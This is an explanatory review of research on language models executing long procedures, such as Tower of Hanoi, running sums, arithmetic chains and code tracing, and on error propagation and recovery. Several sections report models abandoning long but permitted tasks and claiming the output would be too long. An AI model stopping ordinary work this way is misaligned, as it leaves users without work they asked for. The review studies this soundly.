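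Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently at different sizes. That seems right if the difference is real. A computer running the recursive program follows the same procedure at move 40 whether there are 10 disks or 12. A language model generates every move from text that includes the number of disks, so that number can affect how it approaches the whole task. Lawsen notes that with many disks, models tend to skip the intermediate positions in their reasoning and go straight to the final list. A model that does this has no written record of where the disks are.

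### Output limits

Lawsen, who wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* largely with Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from limits on output. The list of moves for a large puzzle doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so the models could not have succeeded. The table shows where that limit falls at 10 tokens per move. Its last column allows for the prompt's instruction to write the complete list of moves whenever the models explored a solution in their reasoning, and again in the final answer.

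| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for a draft and a final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

The objection is correct for 13 or more disks, and the Apple researchers removed those sizes when they revised the paper. But it can't explain the failures that began at 7 or 8 disks, because the list of moves for 8 disks takes up only about 4% of the token budget. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assume 8 tokens per move and also arrive at a limit of 13 disks, but they wrongly state that this limit matches those failures.

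The revision kept the 12-disk puzzle, which is a borderline case. The available space fits one list of moves but not both a draft and a final list, so a model could not follow the instructions in full. Running out of space does not explain an error before move 50. However, a model may take shortcuts from the start if it predicts that the answer will be too long, which could explain the early errors with 12 disks.

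In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit but argues that they chose to stop. In one replication, a model broke off its output, saying it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

### Stopping early

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, 30 problems per size, and had a panel of language models search the chains of thought for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". They call the pattern context anxiety, though they measured text in which a model describes the task as too long, not a feeling. They then separated failures where the model made such a statement and abandoned the task from those where it tried and got the solution wrong.

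| Model | Share of failures in which it abandoned the task |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are the ones the Apple study focused on, and both abandoned nearly all of the hardest puzzles. This may partly explain why Claude's accuracy fell so steeply between 7 and 8 disks. It can't be the whole reason, because the Apple researchers analysed only answers in the requested format and still found wrong moves in them.

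Igbinedion and colleagues also compared attempts by the same model at the same puzzle size, and found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the chain of thought contained one of these statements. The researchers think models stop because they overestimate how many tokens they will need. Models that made such statements overestimated the length of their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the models had finished, so the overestimates may have come after the decision to stop.

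A better test is to make the model stop early less often and see whether accuracy recovers. Researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. With 7 disks, the rate of such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, and accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one extra success in 30 attempts. With 5 disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. For this model at least, most of the attempts that no longer stopped early seem to have failed later, so stopping early had been hiding execution errors more than causing failures.

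### River Crossing

Lawsen's strongest objection concerns River Crossing. The Apple study used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study counted these impossible cases as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in the revision because, they said, six or more pairs would need a larger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution takes 11 crossings, and that the first error came as early as the fourth crossing. So their finding of an early collapse doesn't depend on the impossible cases.

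But the results may depend on the model. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle, with 10 attempts at each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

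The same researchers found that a model that made two hundred correct crossings fails at Tower of Hanoi with about 8 disks, probably because the large crossing puzzle is so repetitive. With a boat that holds four, one pair can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. Each crossing is the same as the one two before it, except that the number of the passenger pair goes up by one, so a model can tell where it is from the last number it wrote. In Tower of Hanoi, the last move alone does not determine the next one.

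With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such pattern, and the difficulty lies in finding a plan. Khan and colleagues tested OpenAI models on River Crossing and concluded that models fail at execution because they lack tools, but their results also depended on planning. Without tools, o4-mini solved no cases and sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved 20 pairs with a boat for four. GPT-4o had the same interpreter but failed on those 20 pairs because it settled on a faulty strategy and never noticed. The evidence is also limited to a handful of conversations, none of which involves Tower of Hanoi.

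### Shorter stretches and a board that keeps track

Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about 8 disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which should have helped if long output were the main problem. Each request gave the position reached so far and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The tests covered 3 to 10 disks, with 10 attempts at each size.

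They infer that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle and not in the length of the output. The case against output length is convincing, but it doesn't quite follow that the puzzle's structure is to blame. Dividing 255 moves among many requests still leaves 255 moves to get right. It also adds a new difficulty, because a model that begins in the middle of a solution has to work out from the pegs alone what the algorithm would do next.

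In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. They began to struggle at only 4 disks. They rarely broke the rules, but in most runs they went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and had software do all the record-keeping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made each move by calling a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the models could see the full history of moves. They did worse than when they wrote the whole list of moves in one go, and their performance collapsed at a smaller number of disks. The failed attempts contained loops. With 8 disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, about 40% of the time it repeated a sequence of moves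 it had already tried from there.

The loops are revealing because there are never more than three legal moves to choose from. If the smallest disk has just moved, moving it again is pointless, which leaves at most one other move. If a different disk has just moved, the smallest disk should go next, and it can go to either of two pegs. The right peg follows a fixed cycle, from A to B to C and back to A with an even number of disks, and in the opposite direction with an odd number. Someone who follows this rule never has to plan ahead and can't get into a loop.

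So a model can fail even when software tracks the whole state, because it still has to choose the right move from the current position. Pushkin and Abbé found that models choose much better when the prompt contains a good strategy. They gave o4-mini such a strategy and one position at a time, and its error rate was at most 8% on any step of puzzles with up to 12 disks. Su and colleagues supplied no strategy. They also ran each test only once, used models without a reasoning mode, and went no higher than 8 disks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

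### Is it a failure of reasoning?

Marcus thinks the Apple results confirm what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. He finds it embarrassing that models can't reliably solve a puzzle whose solution is widely available online. In his view, people can wrongly conclude that a model has a general solution because it succeeds with 4 disks. Mirzadeh instead bases the argument on the process visible in the models' chains of thought, which he told Marcus is "not logical and intelligent". He said the argument doesn't assume that people have no limits.

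Lawsen points out that models wrote correct programs for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, and argues that the models understand the algorithm and only fail to write out the result.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the request for tools to a student complaining about having to do integrals by hand in an exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can do the work. This is a fair reason to forbid tools in a test of execution, but it doesn't make execution a good test of understanding. A student can understand integration perfectly and still make a mistake in a thousand lines of working, or can carefully follow a recipe for that long without understanding it.

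Sinha and colleagues offer a third reading. As Pushkin and Abbé summarise it, the decline comes from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. The collapse would then be a problem of execution and wouldn't show whether the model can plan. But a single wrong move is enough to fail the Apple test, and self-conditioning can't explain the first wrong move in a list unless the chain of thought before the list already contained mistakes.

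The failures are weak evidence that models can't reason, since a model that abandons a list of moves might have been able to finish it, and one that makes a single mistake in 150 moves has still followed the rule 149 times. But they are fairly strong evidence against the idea that models run the algorithm they state, because a system that did so would not do worse on the same opening moves when the tower had two more disks. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who told Marcus that these models don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm, describes them as learning to approximate how an algorithm unfolds. That description fits the evidence better than the claim that models can't reason or the claim that they just won't type out the moves.

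Both sides appeal to human performance. Marcus admits that many people make mistakes with 8 disks, and calls this the weak point of the Apple paper's argument. He replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that people fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. But a model has to find earlier results in its text by attention, which is inexact however much memory the machine has. Khan and colleagues object that the Apple study never tested people. They add that a person facing thousands of moves would sensibly give up, and that the models' shorter chains of thought suggest the models do something similar.

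However, the comparison doesn't entirely favor the models. People usually play Tower of Hanoi with real disks, so they don't have to remember the position, and Marcus thinks a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game. When Su and colleagues gave models the equivalent of real disks, the models did worse.

### Results from newer models

Later models do better but still make mistakes. In the experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues, the six models together solved 1,007 of 1,585 puzzles, or 64%, and accuracy generally fell as the number of disks rose. Two generations of Claude differed mostly in how they failed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 abandoned the task in about three-quarters of its failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about a tenth. In nearly all its other failures, Sonnet 4.5 wrote out a solution that contained an error.

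Pushkin and Abbé tested GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025, on Checker Jumping with its reasoning set to low effort. In the Apple study, models' accuracy had collapsed on this puzzle with 4 checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. GPT-5.2 solved it in all 50 runs with 16 of each colour, or 288 moves, and in 80% of runs with 17. However, the prompt contained the strategy, and the surrounding software took the puzzle one step at a time, compared several answers for each step, and asked the model to look ahead when the answers differed. A similar system has completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of a million moves. When GPT-5.2 had the strategy and only one move to make, but not the rest of this help, it still miscounted long rows of identical checkers. It was wrong more than half the time on the hardest steps with 15 of each colour.

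## Experiments that hand the model the plan

When a model fails at Tower of Hanoi, it is often hard to tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. To avoid this problem, some researchers give the model the whole method and every fact it needs. The steps are easy and their order is fixed, so a failure should come from carrying them out incorrectly. The main exceptions are answers that break off early or come in the wrong format.

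### A running sum

In the test by Sinha and colleagues, the model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn of the conversation, it gets one word and must look up the word's number, add it to the running total, and write the new total. The words are the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. The only state to track is the running total.

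Here is a made-up example in which "alone" is worth −17, "adult" 62 and "drive" 41:

| Turn | Word | Correct total | Total after a slip at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone | −17 | −17 |
| 2 | adult | 45 | 46 |
| 3 | drive | 86 | 87 |
| 4 | alone | 69 | 70 |

The run in the last column fails on task accuracy from turn 2 onwards, although turns 3 and 4 count as correct steps.

The researchers gave this task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (weights), and had them answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at turn 1, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. That works out at no more than about 95.5% accuracy per turn. A model with a constant 99% would take 69 turns to fall that far.

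The near-perfect accuracy at turn 1 is a little misleading, because the total begins at zero and the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. In separate tests, the models were much more accurate when they only had to look up words or only had to add, so the difficulty seems to come from doing both together. Accuracy per turn also kept falling long after turn 1.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. This is surprising, because the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary and medium-sized models already handle the first turn well. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have several internal circuits for the same job, whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by running a smaller model several times at each turn and taking the most common answer, but that helped only slightly.

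### How many steps in one answer

In a second version, the model gets all the words at once and gives only the final total. The researchers searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Longest list | Steps per uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
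| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

The last column applies the horizon formula to each result, assuming a constant error rate. It covers only uncorrected errors, because a model can notice a mistake in its chain of thought and still give the right total. If the rates did stay constant, accuracy would fall to 50% at about three times these lengths.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the length of the list may overstate how many steps a model must do in sequence. A model can also add the numbers in any order, or add them twice and compare. It can do neither with a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, so GPT-5's 2,176 steps do not mean that it could write out the 2,047 moves for 11 disks.

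To address the first problem, the researchers had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), which circuits of fixed depth probably can't do for series of every length. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, but with one they managed much longer series, so the general pattern was the same. But the numbers also get longer as the series goes on, so this test combines long execution with increasingly hard arithmetic.

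The version with one word per turn doesn't have the parallel-addition problem, because the model has to give each total before it sees the next word. But results also depend on how the steps are divided into turns. With the same total number of steps, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer, longer ones, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of intermediate length. A step count from one test therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

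### Self-conditioning

Accuracy per turn could fall simply because the conversation gets longer. It could also fall because of self-conditioning, in which mistakes in the model's earlier answers make new ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the model's earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline had to come from the conversation's length or from something else that changes with it, such as larger totals. Histories with errors were just as long, so any further decline had to come from the errors.

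They found both effects. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when the history contained no errors. This problem largely disappeared in larger models, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect. But these large models also became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

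The models were making new errors, not just carrying old ones forward, because a correct addition to a wrong total counts as correct. It also seems unlikely that they were marked down for returning to the true total. Without writing out their working, even very large models could add only about six numbers, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from 99 earlier turns.

The proposed explanation is that models are trained to continue text in the most probable way, so when the earlier answers are full of wrong sums, another wrong sum becomes more likely. This training is also why a few examples in a prompt can teach a model a new task. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from context, so there is no obvious reason for size to help.

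As in the Apple test, self-conditioning can't explain a run's first error. It therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns, and it doesn't affect horizon length as Sinha and colleagues define it. It matters in tasks that continue after a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely and further damage more likely.

They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of AI agents, and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures in three benchmarks resembled it. This evidence is weaker, since many of those agents were repeating an unsuccessful action, which could just as well happen because they failed to generate a better one.

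### Why thinking removes it

The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when Sinha and colleagues turned on their reasoning mode. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. The software also deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fairly fresh. They add that the chains of thought did not refer back to the earlier answers.

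A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up all the words again from the beginning, so a wrong total in the history can't affect it. If the reasoning models did this, they did better by doing a longer calculation every turn, not by carrying a state more reliably from one turn to the next.

Other remedies helped less. Models that wrote a chain of thought only because they were prompted to still self-conditioned. When prompted to check their previous total before going on, the Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this removes old text along with old errors, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

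Deleting the model's earlier reasoning can also make it fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gpt-oss-120b needs 196 tool calls to complete the MD5 calculation. When its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, 34 runs produced a final fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some of them were abandoned development runs. When the software removed the earlier reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

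It also failed when the same reasoning appeared in its ordinary messages instead of the channel reserved for reasoning. The information was available, but not where it normally appears, which suggests that the failure had more to do with an unfamiliar format than with missing facts. Results on whether to keep or delete old reasoning may therefore depend a lot on how each model was trained, and the Qwen3 result may not hold for other models.

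The failed MD5 runs contained different kinds of execution error. The most common new error was in the step that looks simplest, where the four numbers change places at the end of each round. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did. Random errors at a constant rate would not keep occurring in the same eight rounds. In another set of runs, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the exact tools, attempting each operation three times and choosing the answer by vote. Most failures still came from losing track of the state.

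### What models do with a planted error

Later studies have also altered what a model has already written, mostly to see whether it recovers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the outcomes into three kinds. Suppose someone in a word problem has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers change the model's working to "buys 7 more", for a total of 12. The model may continue with 8 without mentioning the error, point out the error and correct it, or continue with 12.

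Only the last of these passes the error on, and even then the model may do everything else correctly. Self-conditioning differs because an earlier error leads the model to make new ones. Most of the newer studies check only the final answer, so their results can't distinguish self-conditioning from an error that is merely passed on.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) can tell them apart because it scores every step. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed a list of records one at a time and numbered each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's numbers, at about step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the correct count.

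By Sinha and colleagues' measure, those later steps were correct. A single planted error ruined the count but did not make the model worse at adding 1, so an error can spoil a whole run without self-conditioning. This doesn't contradict self-conditioning, since adding 1 is much easier than a lookup and a two-digit addition, and one error in a hundred answers is far fewer than in a history where a large share are wrong.

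Irrelevant text did more damage than the planted error. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model made numbering errors in all 20 runs, but the text had no clear effect on its ability to add the two numbers inside each record. Repeating useful text, the task's own rules, before every record also led to numbering errors in 6 of 8 runs.

Stating the correct count before each message prevented numbering errors. In runs of 200 steps with irrelevant text, 15 of 20 had an error. With the correct count added, none did, and with neutral text of the same length added instead, 19 did. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Only 8 of 15 runs returned to the right count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later lost it again. The reminders came from software that always had the correct count, so these results are evidence about what the model needs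 but not yet a practical remedy.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a related hypothesis, that a model's own earlier output can lower its accuracy even when it is irrelevant to the current problem. The cause would be length or clutter, not errors. The clean histories in the running-sum experiment caused the largest models little trouble over 100 turns, so the effect can't be very strong in every long context. But those histories were short and uniform, unlike a long chain of thought with detours.

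### Why some models recover

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In one condition, they changed the result of a calculation, for example by writing 9 × 4 = 15. They used 100 problems for each type of change.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct start | Accuracy with a planted error |
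|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Larger models clearly did better here, whereas size did not help against self-conditioning in the running sum, but the tasks are very different. Here, a statement like 9 × 4 = 15 is obviously wrong, and the models could check it against the original question and write as much working as they liked. In the running sum, a wrong total looks like any other number, and a model that has to answer immediately has no chance to check it.

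Other changes mattered less. Leaving out steps lowered average accuracy by about two points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by less than one. The second figure probably understates the effect, because some of the remarks gave the answer away. In one example the answer is 19, and the added remarks include Rachel's age, which is 19, and her favourite number, which is also 19.

Reasoning models recover even better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models at five different points. They made changes such as inserting a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the same model continue eight times. In most cases the majority of the continuations still reached the right answer. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy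 after as many as five wrong steps, separated by some of the model's own reasoning.

The models often recovered by expressing doubt, writing things like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" soon after the interruption and then returning to the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning in a more confident style without changing the content, this fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after an interruption raised the recovery rate, mostly by a few percentage points.

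Models write more reasoning when they recover from a disruption. An irrelevant paragraph more than tripled the average length of the chain of thought that followed, although this average includes some extreme cases. For QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, a wrong step lengthened the chain of thought by only about 16%.

In one test, the researchers had a different model take over after the interruption. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, compared with 65% when it continued its own. So recovery depended mostly on the ability of the model that continued, and very little on which model had written the earlier text.

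These studies agree with Sinha and colleagues that room to reason protects a model from earlier mistakes, and that models without that room, and small models in general, tend to accept a wrong value and build on it. But the evidence for recovery comes from fairly short problems, and finding one wrong line in a school maths problem is much easier than finding one wrong move among a thousand. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models had already solved.

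Avoiding errors and repairing them may also be partly separate abilities. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a Python program step by step, with one chance to fix each failure. GPT-5 got furthest and repaired the most failures, but some smaller models were good at repairs without getting very far. The models had to plan their own code, so the result reflects planning as well as execution.

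### Arithmetic procedures

Panda and colleagues ran the largest experiment with a supplied plan. Their benchmark has 55,000 arithmetic procedures, some using a single operation throughout and others mixing all four. They tested 15 open models, whose average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95.

A single error rate that builds up over the steps cannot explain these results. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps implies about 91% per step. At that rate, only about 0.02% of the 95-step procedures would come out right, but the actual figure is more than a thousand times higher.

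The average combines very different models and tasks. Overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b. Suppose that 37% of the combinations of model and procedure fail at any length, perhaps because the model can't do the arithmetic or gives its answer in the wrong format. The remaining 63% would then need an accuracy of about 98.8% per step to produce the average accuracy at 95 steps. This split is hypothetical, but it shows that combinations that always fail can make the error rate of the others look seven times as high. The average curve also can't show whether any particular model's error rate rises, falls or stays the same during a procedure.

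Accuracy also depended on how far back a step had to look for earlier results. It was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back than in the easiest procedures, where each step uses the result just before it. The running sum doesn't test this, because the only earlier result the model needs is its latest total. Tower of Hanoi is a severe test if the model writes only a list of moves. Disk 8 moves once every 256 moves, so the model may have to look that far back to find the disk's position.

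Large numbers probably explain some of the failures. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 points higher than on multiplication and division. The answers to the addition problems never exceeded 10,000, while the typical multiplication answer had 32 digits and the largest had 191. Getting one digit wrong in a 191-digit answer is a failure at long multiplication, but it is weak evidence that a model can't follow a list of steps.

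This can explain only part of the 43-point fall in accuracy. Only 10 of the benchmark's 55 equally sized sets use multiplication or division alone. If each set counts equally, even a fall from 100% to zero in all 10 would lower the average by 18 points, so at least 25 points must come from addition, subtraction and mixed procedures. Some mixed procedures also produce enormous numbers, but their typical answer is close to 1. Panda and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the size of the answer and whether a model got it right.

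The scoring creates another problem. An answer has to match the computer's result after both are rounded to three decimal places, and the prompt requires the model to keep exact values throughout. That isn't possible in decimals for a result like 10 ÷ 3. A model that writes 3.333 and later multiplies by 90 gets 299.97 instead of 300, and scores zero for a reasonable calculation. With very large decimal products, a model could even be marked wrong for an answer more accurate than the computer's, which contains rounding errors. Rounding to three places also makes some problems too easy, since a long product of numbers below 1 usually rounds to zero.

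It is unclear how many answers this affected. Average scores differed by only about two points between procedures that start with whole numbers and those that start with decimals. But whole-number procedures also produce fractions when a division doesn't come out evenly, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. Scoring with a small tolerance or checking each step separately would settle it.

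Many models gave no usable answer. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the total decline, although some of those models would have got the answer wrong anyway. The prompt probably made this worse, because it asked for "all intermediate steps" but also said that the output "must contain only the tagged answer".

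Panda and colleagues also report that models wrote out fewer of the steps as procedures got longer. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses with missing steps rose by 54 percentage points. This resembles the tendency to abandon long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but a step counted as missing wasn't necessarily skipped. A program counted the steps by looking for labels like "Step 5", so it could miss work in another format. gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy of all the models, even though it often gave its answer with no visible steps.

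The experiment is good evidence that length and distant references make written-out procedures harder for open models to follow. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the problem is in the best models.

### Newer models and identical items

In the closest test on commercial models from 2026, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash three tasks, each with a complete plan. In the first, the model follows a chain of words, each of which points to the next. In the second, it applies a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. In the third, it simulates a four-state machine using a table that gives the next state.

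The researchers increased the length up to 320 steps to find the point beyond which a model was usually wrong. They also had the models count rows of identical items.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of words | 299 | 320 or more | 320 or more |
| Running total | 320 or more | 320 or more | 276 |
| Four-state machine | 320 or more | 320 or more | 320 or more |
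| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |

This is much better than the older results on similar tasks. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about half the time after 50 steps of a machine with 2 states and 40 possible actions, but it was always right on a machine with 40 states and 2 actions. Both machines have 80 rules, so the amount of information in the rules evidently isn't what made the first one hard.

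The 2026 models still made mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 got the four-state machine right in 88% of tests across all lengths, so a result of "320 or more" means that it had not collapsed, not that it was reliable. The limit of 320 steps is also too low to show whether these models can match GPT-5's 2,176. Even a longer test would not be directly comparable, because Dai and Fan give the model the numbers directly, so it doesn't have to look them up.

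Counting needs no dictionary or table, and its state is again a single number, yet two of the three models failed at it much earlier than at the other tasks. Dai and Fan tested 205 models and found that the typical model could count only about 50 identical items, while the best reached 627. Turning on reasoning made no difference for the typical model, although it used hundreds of times as many tokens.

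Their explanation is that a model can't tell identical items apart, so it can't record its place. In a list of additions, a model can write the total next to the line it has just processed and find that line again. But in a row of identical letters, writing "37 so far" doesn't show which letter was the 37th.

Such rows can be hard for models even to copy. When Dai and Fan asked two of the models to copy one, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exact up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer rows, Gemini left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, and Claude added as many as 475 that weren't in the original.

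## Tests in which models trace the execution of code

A program specifies each step exactly, so researchers can test execution by giving a model a program and an input and asking what the program would return. This task is called output prediction. The model is not allowed to run the code, though in practice it could often call an interpreter. Some tests also cover the middle of a run. In the benchmark REval, from *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024), the model must predict which statement runs next and what value a variable has at that point. A model can get the next statement right and the value wrong, which is odd because the values determine which statement runs next.

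### Tracing one's own program

In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had models write programs and then trace them. They used problems from HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. They kept only the 480 problems for which every model wrote a program that passed all the tests. Each model then used a chain of thought to predict what its own program would return for the test inputs.

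| Model | HumanEval programs traced correctly | LiveCodeBench programs traced correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 57.3% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 61.6% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 64.0% |

Every model wrote all of these programs correctly, but even o1 at high effort made at least one mistake in tracing about a third of its own contest programs.

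The scoring is strict, however. A program counts only if the model predicts the result for every test input, and HumanEval had about 7 inputs per program and LiveCodeBench about 15. A model could score 64% while getting more than 97% of the individual predictions right. The extra inputs could also explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse on LiveCodeBench. If its errors on different inputs were independent, the extra inputs would have lowered its score from 55% to about 29%, a larger drop than the actual one. The same calculation lowers o1's score only from 97% to 95%, so the harder programs must account for most of its decline.

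The models were best at tracing their own code. DeepSeek-V3 traced 86% of its own HumanEval programs but only 49 to 55% of the other models' programs for the same problems. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias towards familiar coding styles. But when DeepSeek-V3 first rewrote the other models' programs, its accuracy rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so style may explain a fairly small part of the gap. Programs that solve the same problem can also take very different numbers of steps.

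Training can make a model better at writing code without making it better at tracing code. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) compared Code Llama 34B with WizardCoder, a version of the same model trained further on coding tasks. The further training raised the model's score for writing programs from 54% to 73%, but did not make it significantly better at predicting a given program's output. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reported that the specialised model Qwen3-coder was worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-235B at reasoning about the path a program takes through its code.

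### The first results, from 2024

Gu and colleagues' CRUXEval benchmark, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, became the standard test of output prediction. They filtered out functions that required difficult arithmetic or many execution steps, so that a good programmer could work out each answer in about a minute without taking notes. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 82% with a chain of thought.

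Some of GPT-4's failures involved very few steps. One function returns "Half Life" if a number is between 0 and 1,000 and isn't 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. For the input 6173, GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" instead of "Not found".

Two other studies from that time seem to contradict each other. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models, including GPT-4, could not reliably simulate more complex programs. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 executed 26 textbook algorithms, from bubble sort to finding shortest paths, with no wrong answers in 260 attempts.

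The biggest difference between the two studies is the number of steps. La Malfa and colleagues found GPT-4 reliable on programs of 10 to 50 lines that only add, subtract and copy values, but it struggled with loops inside loops, where the number of steps multiplies. With an input of 10, three nested loops run the innermost instruction 1,000 times. Zheng and colleagues used inputs of 9 or 10 items for simple algorithms and 5 or fewer for most complex ones, and mention answers of about 100 lines.

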